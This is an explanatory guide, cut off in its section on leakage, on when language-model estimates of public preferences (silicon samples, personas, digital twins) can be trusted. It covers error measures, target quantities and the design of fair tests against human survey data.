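# When to trust an AI model's estimates of what people want

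## How language models are used to estimate preferences

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next. Most people know these models as chatbots. Since about 2022, researchers and companies have also used them to estimate what people want, such as which candidate voters prefer, whether residents would accept a zoning change, or which of ten product ideas shoppers like best. Instead of interviewing a thousand people, as a pollster would, they generate a thousand answers with a model and count them. Researchers call the generated answers synthetic responses and call a set of them that stands for a population a silicon sample.

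A synthetic response is a prediction about people rather than an answer anyone gave. Some of these predictions are good, and a good, inexpensive one is useful, but it is hard to know in advance which ones are good.

### Who uses the method, and why

Researchers use language models to estimate preferences mainly because fewer people answer surveys than used to. The University of Michigan's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026) reports that this decline has made polling far more expensive, and that some researchers are exploring whether synthetic respondents could fill the gap. The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, recruits its panel by posting letters to randomly chosen home addresses. In June 2026, 86% of the panel members it approached for one survey replied, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the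 panel or later dropped out (*The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026). By comparison, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that named silicon sampling, describes a study that simulated 2,107 people and generated about 4,000 short texts for $29.

Commercial interest is easiest to see in market research. Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs tested synthetic shoppers against 57 American surveys in which 9,300 people had rated how willing they were to buy proposed personal-care products. Popular AI (2026), in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*, points out that the surveys recorded answers to hypothetical questions, not purchases. Wihbey and D'Alonzo published guidance on silicon sampling for communications staff in 2025.

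Political campaigns are exploring synthetic focus groups, in which a model simulates a group of voters. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team wrote rules for when a party could reasonably use one. Novelli accepts synthetic focus groups for internal brainstorming, but not for deciding on an alliance. Public bodies face budget pressure too, but documented cases of one relying on synthetic responses are hard to find.

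A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, judged in 2026 that the use of AI to collect survey data, including synthetic responses, was still relatively uncommon. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, saw particularly serious risks to validity when researchers use synthetic responses for more than pretesting, pilot work and exploration. Pew does not use them for its published results, according to *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026). Readers of polls can still encounter them, and *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists synthetic surveys among the things that made the last American election hard to poll.

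### Four ways to get an estimate

The simplest way to estimate preferences with a language model is to ask a chatbot directly, for example, what share of adults approve of the president. If the chatbot can search the web, its answer may be a published poll result, which is as reliable as the poll itself. Without search, the answer is a mix of old polls in the training text and extrapolation, and the user can't tell how much comes from each. The model also produces no individual answers for the user to inspect.

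In the persona method, the user gives the model a survey question and a short description of a person, usually demographic. The model then generates the answer that such a person might give. The user repeats this for hundreds or thousands of personas and tallies the answers. The term "silicon sampling" originally referred to this method.

A digital twin replaces the short description with a long record of one real person. Park and colleagues (2024), as summarised in the online literature review *AI-generated survey data*, interviewed each participant for two hours and gave the model the full transcript with every question. They conducted 1,000 interviews, according to slides from the National Academies. Building twins therefore still requires interviewing people. Twins make sense when someone wants to keep asking the same people new questions, or wants a prediction about a particular person.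 They overlap with personas, because a persona with enough detail about a real individual is already a sort of twin, and a researcher can combine the answers of many twins to estimate the opinion of a whole country.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A developer pairs each question from past surveys, and often each group, with the answers people gave, then trains the model further on those pairs. This moves the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options closer to the shares of people who chose them. The result is more like a statistical model fitted to survey data than a conversation, and it requires many existing human answers. Suh and colleagues reported in 2025 that the improvement in matching human answers carried over to topics and populations outside the training surveys.

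People also combine these methods, for instance by running personas through a fine-tuned model. "We used AI to poll voters" could describe any of them, and a test of one method is weak evidence of how well the others work.

### One persona, from profile to total

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) includes a complete persona procedure, so it is a good example to follow. Its publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and stands to gain if synthetic surveys fail, but the steps in the procedure are ordinary.

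Morris began with 1,500 American adults who had answered a Verasight poll in June 2025, and created a persona for each by filling in a template with their age, gender, race, education, income, state, region, ideology and party. One persona was a 61-year-old white woman in Florida who had a bachelor's degree and an income between $50,000 and $75,000, was a moderate, and voted as an independent.

Morris prompted the model to stand in for a human respondent and gave it the persona, the question and the permitted answers. The question was whether the person approved of the way Donald Trump was handling his job. The answers ranged from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", plus "don't know/not sure", and Morris randomised which end of the scale came first, as a pollster would. The model had to return one of the options word for word. Morris ran this for all 1,500 personas on several OpenAI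 models, and GPT-4o-mini came closest to the real poll.

After that, the arithmetic is the same as in any poll. Each respondent has a weight, which is larger when the sample has too few people like them. The share for an answer is the sum of the weights of everyone who gave it, divided by the sum of all the weights. If the woman in Florida has a weight of 1.2 (a made-up figure) and the model's answer for her persona is "somewhat disapprove", then 1.2 is added to the total for that answer.

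In total, 39% of the synthetic answers were approvals and 60% were disapprovals. Among the real people, 42% approved, 55% disapproved and 3% did not know. Almost none of the synthetic answers were "don't know".

Part of that last gap may come from the prompt rather than the model. Morris asked for the response that was "most likely" given the persona. If 70% of a certain kind of person disapprove, a model that predicted this rate perfectly would still return "disapprove" for every one of them, so the estimate would be 100%. An answer that is not the most likely one for any persona would not appear at all. Drawing answers at random in proportion to the model's probabilities avoids this mistake, provided those probabilities are reasonably accurate.

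Morris took the profiles from people Verasight had already polled, which suits a test but is pointless in practice, since anyone who has those people's profiles could have their answers too. A user without a survey has to borrow profiles from an older one or generate them at random from the known makeup of the population, as Sun and colleagues tried in 2024. Some of the most useful items are hard to get this way; the American census, for example, has no question about party.

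### Where the idea came from

Argyle and colleagues studied GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, in a paper they circulated in 2022 and published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They argued that GPT-3 had many biases, each belonging to some group of people, and that the right description could elicit a particular group's bias. They called this property algorithmic fidelity, which they defined as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in real groups of people. At the time, most researchers treated bias in language models as a defect and assumed it ran in one direction.

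A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word based on the text so far. "Home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". A longer text, such as a first-person backstory, also changes these probabilities. Training text contains an enormous amount of writing by and about churchgoers, union members and Texans, and much of it links who people are to what they think. If the prompt describes a conservative who goes to church every week and ends with "In 2016, I voted for", the probabilities for the next word should reflect that description.

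Left to itself, though, GPT-3 reflects whoever wrote the internet. Silicon sampling was the proposed correction. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The overall vote share is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

the vote share within each kind of backstory, times how common that backstory is, summed over all of them. Argyle and colleagues took P(B) from a real and nationally representative survey, the American National Election Studies, and left only P(V | B) to the model.

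In the study by Argyle and colleagues, readers who saw short lists of words about Democrats and Republicans judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. The simulated vote matched the survey respondent's reported vote in 85% to 89% of cases in 2012, 2016 and 2020. Among pure independents in 2020, it matched in 53% of cases, which is close to chance for a choice between two candidates. The paper's claims were narrower than its reputation suggests. Argyle and colleagues said that researchers in American politics could confidently use a silicon sample to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects, but only after establishing fidelity for the topic at hand. They did not claim to simulate individuals. They also suggested that such models could be useful "in the absence of human data", and much of the later commercial interest rests on that possibility.

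### Why it can fail

If the training text contains little writing by some group, the model's estimate of P(V | B) for that group may be poor, and a correct P(B) won't fix it. Courtney Kennedy says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling that studies have found AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, do worse on Republican views than on Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults in Pew's own test of digital twins.

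Later training adds a different problem. After a model first learns from text, developers train it further to be a helpful and inoffensive chatbot, largely by rewarding answers that human raters like. This improves the model as an assistant but quite possibly makes it a worse stand-in for the public, since some people hold views that no rater would reward. The GPT-3 that Argyle and colleagues used had not gone through this further training. Lyman and colleagues, several of them from the same group, reported in 2025 that such training suppresses minority opinions.

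A model's knowledge can also be out of date, because its training text stops at some date and opinion keeps changing. Morris included a question about limiting local zoning rules as part of the "Abundance Agenda", a debate he thought was too recent for the model to have seen. Among real people, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to keep them and 29% did not know. In the synthetic sample, 59% wanted to limit them, 41% wanted to keep them and nobody was unsure, so it got the more popular side wrong. This isn't a clean test of outdated knowledge, because the question also has no obvious party line, which removes the strongest clue in a persona, and arguments about zoning are much older than the slogan.

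More capable models can be worse at estimating preferences. In Morris's comparison, the average error ranged from 4 to 23 points across OpenAI models, and o3 and GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

### Sampling error, bias and RMSE

Two kinds of error matter here, and they behave differently as a sample grows.

Sampling error comes from chance in who, or what, ends up in the sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For a simple random sample and a share near one half, the usual 95% margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the sample size, which is 3.1 points for 1,000 people and half that for 4,000. Real polls have somewhat larger margins because weighting reduces precision. Pew Research Center reports ±1.8 points for the 3,488 people in its June 2026 survey and ±1.4 for the 9,750 people in the wave before it.

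Synthetic responses cost almost nothing, so researchers can collect enough of them to make sampling error as small as they like. According to *AI-generated survey data*, Sun and colleagues needed only about 200 synthetic respondents for a stable estimate of the 2020 vote, meaning one that would be nearly the same on another run. More responses do not reduce bias, which is error in one direction that does not average out. If the model leans four points towards one candidate, the estimate will still be off by four points after a million responses.

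The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, sums up the misses over several questions: square each miss, average the squares and take the square root. Large misses count most. GPT-3 in the study by Argyle and colleagues gives a small example, with the Republican share of the two-party vote in each election:

| Election | GPT-3 | Survey | Miss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | −1.3 |
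| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | −4.5 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | +6.0 |

The average miss is less than 0.1 points because the overestimates and underestimates happen to cancel. The RMSE is √((1.3² + 4.5² + 6.0²) / 3), or about 4.4 points. The cancelling would not have helped someone who needed a figure for 2020, when the estimate was off by 6 points.

GPT-3's estimate of 47.2% was off from the survey's figure. But Trump's actual share of the two-party vote in 2020 was about 47.7%, much closer to GPT-3's estimate than to the survey's. This may well be luck, since the model was given the survey respondents' own profiles and should have reproduced their answers. Still, how good the estimate was depends on whether someone needed the survey result or the election result.

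## Stating what the decision needs and how much error it can bear

As with GPT-3's figure for 2020, nobody can grade an estimate of what people want without first choosing the number it should match. So no model is trustworthy about preferences in general. Evidence can show only that a particular procedure came close to a particular number for one population at one time.

In *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) define a target as the answers of a stated population, at a stated time, to a stated questionnaire, so changing any of the three changes the target. "Do you support night buses?" and "Would you pay £30 a year for night buses?" will probably get different answers from the same residents in the same week, and a model that matches the answers to one question may not match the answers to the other.

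Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that good performance carries over to another use or a later date. A model that translates questionnaires from English into Spanish and Chinese reasonably well may do much worse with another language. Providers also update models without notice, and public opinion changes. The task force also suspects that models are least accurate for the groups that cost most to survey, where they would save the most money.

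Nobody can test the model until someone has written down what it is supposed to estimate, such as "the share of adults living in the city in March who would answer yes to this question".

### Five target quantities

Most decisions need one of five things from an estimate, and each tolerates a different kind of error.

| Target quantity | A decision that needs it | What must hold for the model's errors |
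| --- | --- | --- |
| Share | Whether to put a levy to a ballot | They average about zero over the population |
| Ranking | Which three of ten product ideas to develop | They differ between options by less than the real gaps do |
| Treatment effect | Whether a leaflet is worth printing | They average the same with and without the leaflet |
| Subgroup gap | Whether older residents need a separate campaign | They average the same in both groups |
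| One person's choice | Which treatment an unconscious patient would want | The error for that person is close to zero |

The right-hand column follows from algebra. Call a person's answer Y, the model's answer for that person Ŷ, and the error ε = Ŷ − Y. The estimated share is off by the average of ε. The estimated effect of a leaflet is off by the average of ε among people who saw the leaflet, minus the average among people who didn't. If a model overstates support by eight points in both groups, its estimate of the share is eight points too high, but its estimate of the leaflet's effect has no error. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) states the general requirement that the average defining the quantity must be the same with the model's answers as with human ones, and that the model must not have been trained on the study.

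Subtracting one estimate from another cancels some of the error, but the difference can still be far off. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as a random person from each of 12 countries, then averaged the six. All six models shared 58% of the error variance, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country, so it cancels when one country's figure is subtracted from another's. The average error still fell only from 19.9 points for a country's share to 16.6 points for the difference between two countries, because a difference also contains the errors specific to each country. This was a bare version of the method, with no persona beyond the country.

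A model can estimate overall support correctly and still get the gap between subgroups wrong. Suppose that 70% of residents under 40 and 42% of older residents support a levy, and that the two groups are the same size, so overall support is 56%. A model that estimates 58% and 54% for the two groups also gets 56% overall, but its gap is 4 points when the real one is 28. Hou and Wang describe how errors can offset each other like this, and they treat individual answers, overall distributions, relationships between answers, and subgroup gaps as separate levels of evidence. They place the accuracy of whatever statistic the analyst computes, and of its stated uncertainty, above those levels.

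Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate treatment effects either. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three models with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. They found only a weak correlation between how closely the simulated answers resembled human ones and how accurate the simulated effects were. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the effects less accurate. The accuracy a user needs also depends on the decision. To pick the better of two leaflets, the user only needs to know which has the larger effect, but planning the size of a trial requires a good estimate of how large the effect is.

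One person's choice is the hardest to predict, because errors can't average out as they can across a group. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, found that no model predicted a particular person's answers better than simply using how often other people gave each answer.

### What people say, do and would conclude

"Support for the levy" has at least three meanings. It can mean the answer residents give a pollster, an actual choice such as a vote, or the judgement residents would reach after hearing the costs and arguing with each other. A citizens' assembly tries to find out the third.

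What people say they want, what they choose and what they would support after discussion can all differ. Stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and what sounds respectable, as *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarises the economic literature, while people choose under constraints and trade-offs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 56% of residents tell a pollster they support a levy, 47% of voters vote for it, and 63% of a citizens' assembly would back it after two weekends of discussion. A model's estimate of 56% is then exactly right for the poll, nine points too high for the vote and seven points too low for the assembly. None of the three figures is the real preference that the others distort. A council about to hold a ballot needs to know the vote, while a council that wants a policy people will still defend in five years might reasonably prefer the assembly's view.

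Most tests of synthetic responses compare them with what people say in surveys, because that is the human data researchers have. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that agreement with survey answers cannot show that a synthetic sample predicts behaviour, or even that it preserves the human relationship between intentions and actions. The paper comes from a joint research programme with Artificial Societies, a vendor of synthetic populations, yet it calls for a harder test than vendors usually face. There is some evidence that the distinction between survey answers and behaviour matters. Zerhoudi cites work by Chen in which simulated shoppers reproduced the decisions of buyers more closely than those of non-buyers, an error that could inflate a sales forecast.

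The judgements people would reach after reflection are even harder to check, because few human benchmarks exist. Telling the model to think carefully probably doesn't help much. Its answer may be more considered, but it would still come from the model's reflection rather than the residents'.

### When there is no settled preference to find

Some people have no view, like the real respondents who answered "don't know" to Morris's zoning question. The correct estimate for them is "undecided", and a model that divides them between yes and no assigns each of them a preference they don't have.

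*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) isolated this failure using formal rankings. For example, if a resident ranks four possible bus stops in the order hospital, station, university, stadium, her ranking doesn't determine whether she would prefer a route serving the hospital and the stadium or one serving the station and the university. That depends on how much more she cares about the hospital than the rest, and nobody asked her that.

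Hosseini and colleagues put questions of this form to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, using a ranking of 50 items. When one bundle was better item for item, all four models chose it every time. When the ranking did not determine which bundle was better, GPT-5.2 recognised this in 17% of cases and the other three never did. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when the other bundle held twenty items. They usually didn't mention that they were assuming this bundle was better. Letting them write code made no difference, because they wrote the same assumption into the program.

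Letting a model answer "not enough information to decide" can make it less accurate on questions that do have an answer. In a related task, the four models had to work out from a list of pairwise comparisons whether a person preferred one item to another. With that option, all four correctly identified every case that had no answer, but Claude's accuracy on the cases that had one fell from 100% to 33%.

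These percentages don't transfer to a persona poll, because the models were given rankings in a prompt rather than asked to simulate voters, and newer models have since replaced all four. The practical lesson that probably does transfer is that anyone commissioning an estimate should assess the undecided share separately and check that the model doesn't undercount or overcount undecided people. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which concerns models' own values, also shows that a forced choice between two options lumps together strong preference, indifference and uncertainty. Adding or removing a neutral option therefore changes what the question measures.

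### A night-bus levy

Suppose a council wants to put a levy for night buses to a ballot, but only if a majority supports it. A model estimates that 56% are in favour. The council has records of the model's errors on similar questions, which have an RMSE of 6 percentage points. These figures are invented.

If the past errors follow a normal distribution and have no bias, their standard deviation is also 6. True support is below 50% only if the model has overestimated by more than 6 points, or one standard deviation. The chance of that is about 16%.

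Now suppose the model has a bias of 4 points towards support. The squared RMSE is the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard deviation of the random error, so that standard deviation is √(6² − 4²), or about 4.5 points. The best guess for true support is now 52%, only 0.45 standard deviations above 50%, and the chance that there is no majority is about 33%. The RMSE is 6 in both cases, so the council can't tell from the RMSE alone which situation it is in.

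| Bias within an RMSE of 6 | Chance that true support is below 50% | Estimate needed for a 5% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16% | 60% |
| 4 points towards support | 33% | 61% |
| 4 points towards opposition | 1% | 53% |

If the estimate is unbiased, it needs to be about 60% yes, a 20-point lead over no, before the council's risk falls to 5%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

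- The error on this question comes from the same distribution as the past ones. If the levy is a new kind of question for the model, or the provider has updated the model, it may not.
- Large misses are as rare as a normal distribution implies. Morris's zoning estimate was 31 points too high for the share wanting to limit the rules, and a normal distribution with an RMSE of 6 would almost never produce a miss that size.
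- The council knows the RMSE exactly. If it comes from only ten past questions, the 95% range for the true value runs from about 4 to 10.5 points, and the 16% becomes anything from 8% to 28%.
- The council knew nothing about support beforehand. If similar levies usually fail, the risk is higher.
- The 56% refers to the people who will vote, with the undecided left out.

The right limit on the chance of losing depends on the stakes, so it need not be 5%. If winning the ballot has value G to the council and losing it does harm L, going ahead is worthwhile on average when the chance of losing is below G / (G + L). A limit of 5% makes sense if a defeat is 19 times as bad as a win is good. If a defeat is only twice as bad, the limit is 33%, and a council with the biased model would be right at that limit.

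The council should set the limit before seeing the estimate. Rothschild and colleagues say that researchers should define acceptable performance before they use a model in production. Zerhoudi also sets the acceptable error independently of how precise the human data are, because a margin that widened with uncertainty would make an imprecise benchmark easier to match. When simulations are cheap, a faction can also commission them until one gives the result it wants, and setting the limit in advance at least makes this harder to disguise.

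### How the evidence required rises with the use

The AAPOR task force distinguishes three uses of synthetic responses, in rising order of risk: testing a questionnaire before people see it, filling gaps in human data, and replacing people altogether.

Pretesting a questionnaire needs the least evidence, because real people will still answer the final version. Trying it on simulated respondents can reveal a question that nobody can reach or a wording with two meanings, and a researcher can check each problem by reading the question. A more ambitious pretest forecasts the answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, ranked 22 questions by average answer and found a correlation of 0.71 between the simulated and human rankings. The median error was 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the error was within 10 points for 14 of the 22 questions.

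*Probable but Not Valid* is less encouraging. Its models' forecasts were less accurate than predictions based on how often other respondents gave each answer, and it concludes that models can supply rough first figures but cannot replace a pilot study or a pretest. Both papers found that synthetic answers vary too little. In *Probable but Not Valid*, the typical standard deviation was between 24% and 59% of the human one. The sample needed for a given margin of error grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher who planned a survey from those answers would recruit only about a seventeenth to a third of the people needed.

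Filling gaps means generating answers that respondents skipped, or estimating the views of groups that the survey barely reached. Pollsters already do something similar with statistical models that combine survey answers with census counts. Other people can inspect the assumptions in those models, but nobody can see how a language model extrapolates. The danger is greatest for groups with few or no human respondents, which also have the least data to check the answers against. Rothschild and colleagues suggest comparing the results with those of ordinary statistical imputation and with outside benchmarks, since the missing answers are unknown.

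The task force reports no consensus on when, if ever, synthetic answers can replace human ones without changing what is being measured. It recommends including at least some human respondents even when synthetic answers are used this way. Wihbey and D’Alonzo, in *AI Simulations of Audience Attitudes and Policy Preferences*, also conclude that models are generally not reliable substitutes, especially in policy settings. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) is more permissive. It would allow a model to replace people for estimating some averages and effects, provided the model first passes an equivalence test, which requires showing that the error is smaller than a set margin. Finding no difference isn't enough, because a small or noisy test will often miss a real one.

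For political parties, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, start from what a focus group is for. If the party wants to see how voters work out what an issue means to them by talking to each other, only a human group will do, however low the stakes. If it wants to compare messages or test a plan against different scenarios, a simulation may help, and the conditions depend on the cost of being wrong:

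- For internal brainstorming, personas with no voter data behind them are acceptable.
- For reversible choices, such as scheduling or drafting answers to common questions, the simulation should draw on real data about voters, preferably with a round of correction by real people.
- For paid advertising and voter targeting, correction by real people is compulsory. Even then the simulation can suggest what to test next, but the party needs evidence from live groups or experiments before it goes ahead.

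Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an imaginary campaign that has three messages for swing voters. A simulation ranks message A first and B second, and the party drops C. In live groups, B gets the strongest response, and people doubt A for reasons that hadn't come up in the simulation. The party chooses B. A second simulation shows that opponents could attack B on cost, so the party rewrites it and tests it on a final live group before buying advertisements. If the party had stopped after the first simulation, it would have chosen A. Because the example is invented, it isn't evidence that simulations get such rankings wrong.

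Novelli and colleagues also describe a harm that accuracy tests would not detect. A party that gets used to instant simulations may gradually lose the skill of judging how a room of real voters is reacting, because its staff get less practice, even if it keeps its qualitative researchers. A weakness of their scheme is that it grades a simulation by the data that went into it and sets no limit on its error. A simulation built from detailed voter records can still be off by ten points, so a party that follows the scheme also needs to know how large the errors in its past simulations were.

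## Designing a fair test against human data

Measuring a simulation's errors requires comparing its estimates with answers from real people. That comparison involves at least six choices, and getting any of them wrong can make a poor model look good or, less often, a good one look poor. Choosing fairly is much easier before the model's estimates are available.

### 1. Choose the human benchmark

The benchmark has to measure the target quantity as the user has defined it. The data also has to be good, and a lot of inexpensive survey data is poor.

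In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as a list of home addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed themselves up, often through an online advertisement and usually for a reward. Some click through surveys without trying to answer truthfully, and pollsters call them bogus respondents.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes how Pew Research Center looked for bogus respondents in a November 2024 opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults. The survey included four trap questions about things almost nobody has done. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments from a federal agency that closed in 1920. Overall, 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

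Bogus respondents add noise to a survey and also inflate the share of yes answers, because they tend to say yes to everything. Suppose that 5% of residents use night buses every week, and that a tenth of an opt-in sample says yes whatever the question. The survey will show 14.5%, and a model that correctly estimates 5% will appear off by 9.5 points. Bogus respondents also often claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, so the benchmark is least reliable for some of the groups where a model most needs testing.

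Screening out bogus respondents helps only partly. In Pew's survey, 7% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes/no questions, and removing everyone who fell for a trap question cut this to 1%. Keeping only people Pew could match to a voter register instead raised the 7% to 12%, because many honest respondents had declined to give their names and addresses. All three screening methods that Mercer tested also made the sample's estimate of the 2024 vote slightly worse. Bogus respondents tend to say they voted for the winner, and their false Trump votes had offset an overestimate of Democratic support.

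Pew recruits its own panel by random sampling, so it has an interest in this result, but a thousand people claiming to be astronauts is hard to explain innocently. A probability sample is the better benchmark where one exists. Someone who has only opt-in data should at least include trap questions, and shouldn't score a model on rare behaviours or on young adults alone.

### 2. Find the noise ceiling

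People do not always repeat their own answers, so we shouldn't expect a model to match all of them. If people who take a survey twice give the same answer 80% of the time, that 80% is the noise ceiling, and a model that matches 68% of their answers reaches 68/80, or 85%, of it.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 American adults 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and asked them again two weeks later. People repeated 79.5% of their answers, which is the ceiling for a simulation's accuracy. A simulation that had only a person's demographics matched 60.4% of their answers, or 76% of the ceiling. One that had a long interview and other survey answers matched 72.8%, or 92% of the ceiling.

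The 76% sounds respectable, but giving everyone the most common answer to each question matched 59.3%, which is already 75% of the ceiling. It is more informative to count only the progress from there:

(accuracy − accuracy of the most common answer) / (ceiling − accuracy of the most common answer).

On this scale the demographic simulation scores 5% and the richer one 67%.

A model's accuracy can also exceed retest agreement, despite the name "ceiling". Suppose that on any given day each person has a 90% chance of giving their usual answer to a yes/no question. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 90% of the time. Some people also really change their minds between the two surveys. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) therefore treats human retests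 as a lower bound on how reliable people's answers are.

The highest possible correlation with a benchmark is the square root of the benchmark's reliability, which is the share of its variation that isn't noise. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with survey averages from different societies. About a fifth of the variation between societies was sampling noise, so even a model that matched every true average would have had a correlation of only about 0.90 with the survey.

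The ceiling also depends on which questions are in the test. In the data behind *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), people matched their own earlier answers 82% of the time and the model matched 76%. The model tended to do worst on the questions that people answered inconsistently, so a ceiling taken from another survey could be badly wrong.

When the target is a share of the population, the noise in the human benchmark is sampling error. Its standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 people and 5 points with a subgroup of 100. The squares of independent errors add up, so if a model's RMSE over many subgroups of that size is 6 points, the model's own error is only √(6² − 5²), or about 3.3 points.

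A benchmark may be too small to distinguish a good model from a bad one. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) took 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires and repeatedly split the people into halves. The correlation between the questionnaires typically differed by 0.24 between halves. The simulated correlations were typically off by 0.26, so the simulations were nearly as good as a second group of real people, but only because a group that small gave such unreliable estimates.

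### 3. Set rivals that the model has to beat

A model's score means little until someone compares it with the scores of simpler methods on the same questions. These methods include always guessing the most common answer, reusing last year's poll, predicting answers from demographics with a regression, and asking people who know the subject for forecasts.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four language models with several simple prediction methods. The simple methods were fitted to half of the respondents in two large surveys, and all the predictions were tested on people from the other half. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the best language model predicted 58.9% of individual answers. A table listing the most common answer among people with the same demographics did equally well, and a regression reached 62.2%. On 16 questions about values,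 asked in 63 countries, the table got 38.8% right and the best language model 27.7%. The strongest of the four language models was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones might do better.

A defender of the models could reasonably object that the competing methods had thousands of human answers to the test questions, while someone with a new question has none. In the study by Park and colleagues, a statistical model trained on other participants' answers to the target questions was right 72.6% of the time. The richest simulation did just as well without those answers, which is impressive if the question is new but of little use if the user already has the answers. The competing methods should have exactly the information the user would have in practice.

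For a new question, the baseline is usually the nearest old poll, which is hard to beat because most opinions change slowly. Park and colleagues also tried predicting everyone's answer from the most common answer in the public 2022 survey, which required no model or new data. This matched 56.3% of answers on the 132 questions that recurred.

A council could collect expert forecasts in an afternoon by asking five of its officers, before the results come in, to write down what share of residents they expect to support the levy. Researchers rarely do anything like this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a review by Anthis and colleagues, which found that only one of 53 studies compared a model's predictions on new scenarios with predictions by people.

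### 4. Choose measures that fit the target quantity

| Target quantity | Suitable measure |
| --- | --- |
| Share | Absolute error in points, or RMSE over many questions |
| Full spread of answers | Distance between the two distributions |
| Ranking | Rank correlation, or how often the top choices agree |
| Treatment effect | Error in the effect, and how often its direction is right |
| Subgroup gap | Error in the gap |
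| One person's choice | Accuracy compared with the most common answer, or a score for stated probabilities |

Correlation is the measure most likely to mislead someone who needs a share, because it ignores scale. Here are invented figures for four proposals:

| Proposal | Real support | Model's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 50% |
| B | 35% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 70% |
| D | 45% | 80% |

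The correlation is a perfect 1, so the model would be an excellent guide to which proposal is most popular. But its average error is 27.5 points, and it estimates at least 50% support for four proposals that would all lose a vote.

Accuracy has a different weakness in that it overrates models when most people give the same answer. If 90% of residents want weekly bin collections, a model that answers "yes" for everyone is 90% accurate, even though it identifies none of the residents who disagree and puts support at 100%. A model that answers "yes" for a random 90% of residents and "no" for the rest gets the share exactly right, but its accuracy is only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Choosing by accuracy would therefore pick the model with the worse estimate of the share.

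One way to avoid this is to ask the model for probabilities and score those. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If 90% of residents say yes, stating 90% for every resident scores 0.09 and stating 100% scores 0.10, so the forecast that matches the actual rate scores better.

For a question with several answers, the simplest distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the synthetic and human shares. In Morris's zoning question, the shares differed by 31 points for limiting the rules, 2 for keeping them and 29 for "don't know". The distance is therefore 31 points, so 31% of the synthetic answers would have to change to match the human shares. On an ordered scale, the earth mover's distance also counts how many steps each answer has to move, so confusing "strongly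 approve" with "somewhat approve" adds less to the distance than confusing it with "strongly disapprove".

A good result on one measure is weak evidence of good results on others. When Chen and colleagues asked models for probabilities, the overall spread of answers on the General Social Survey was close to the human one, but the models greatly exaggerated how much groups differ. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, compared with up to 67% in the simulations. Highly accurate labels can also produce biased estimates of the relationships between variables. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a computer simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate gave a regression estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

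### 5. Keep the benchmark's answers out of the model

Leakage occurs when a model's training data includes the benchmark's answers or reports of them. It is a particular problem for polls, because news sites and encyclopedias repeat the results. Searching the training text for the questionnaire can't rule out leakage, even where a developer allows it. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) explains that paraphrased and translated copies of test items can get past filters and still raise a model's score.

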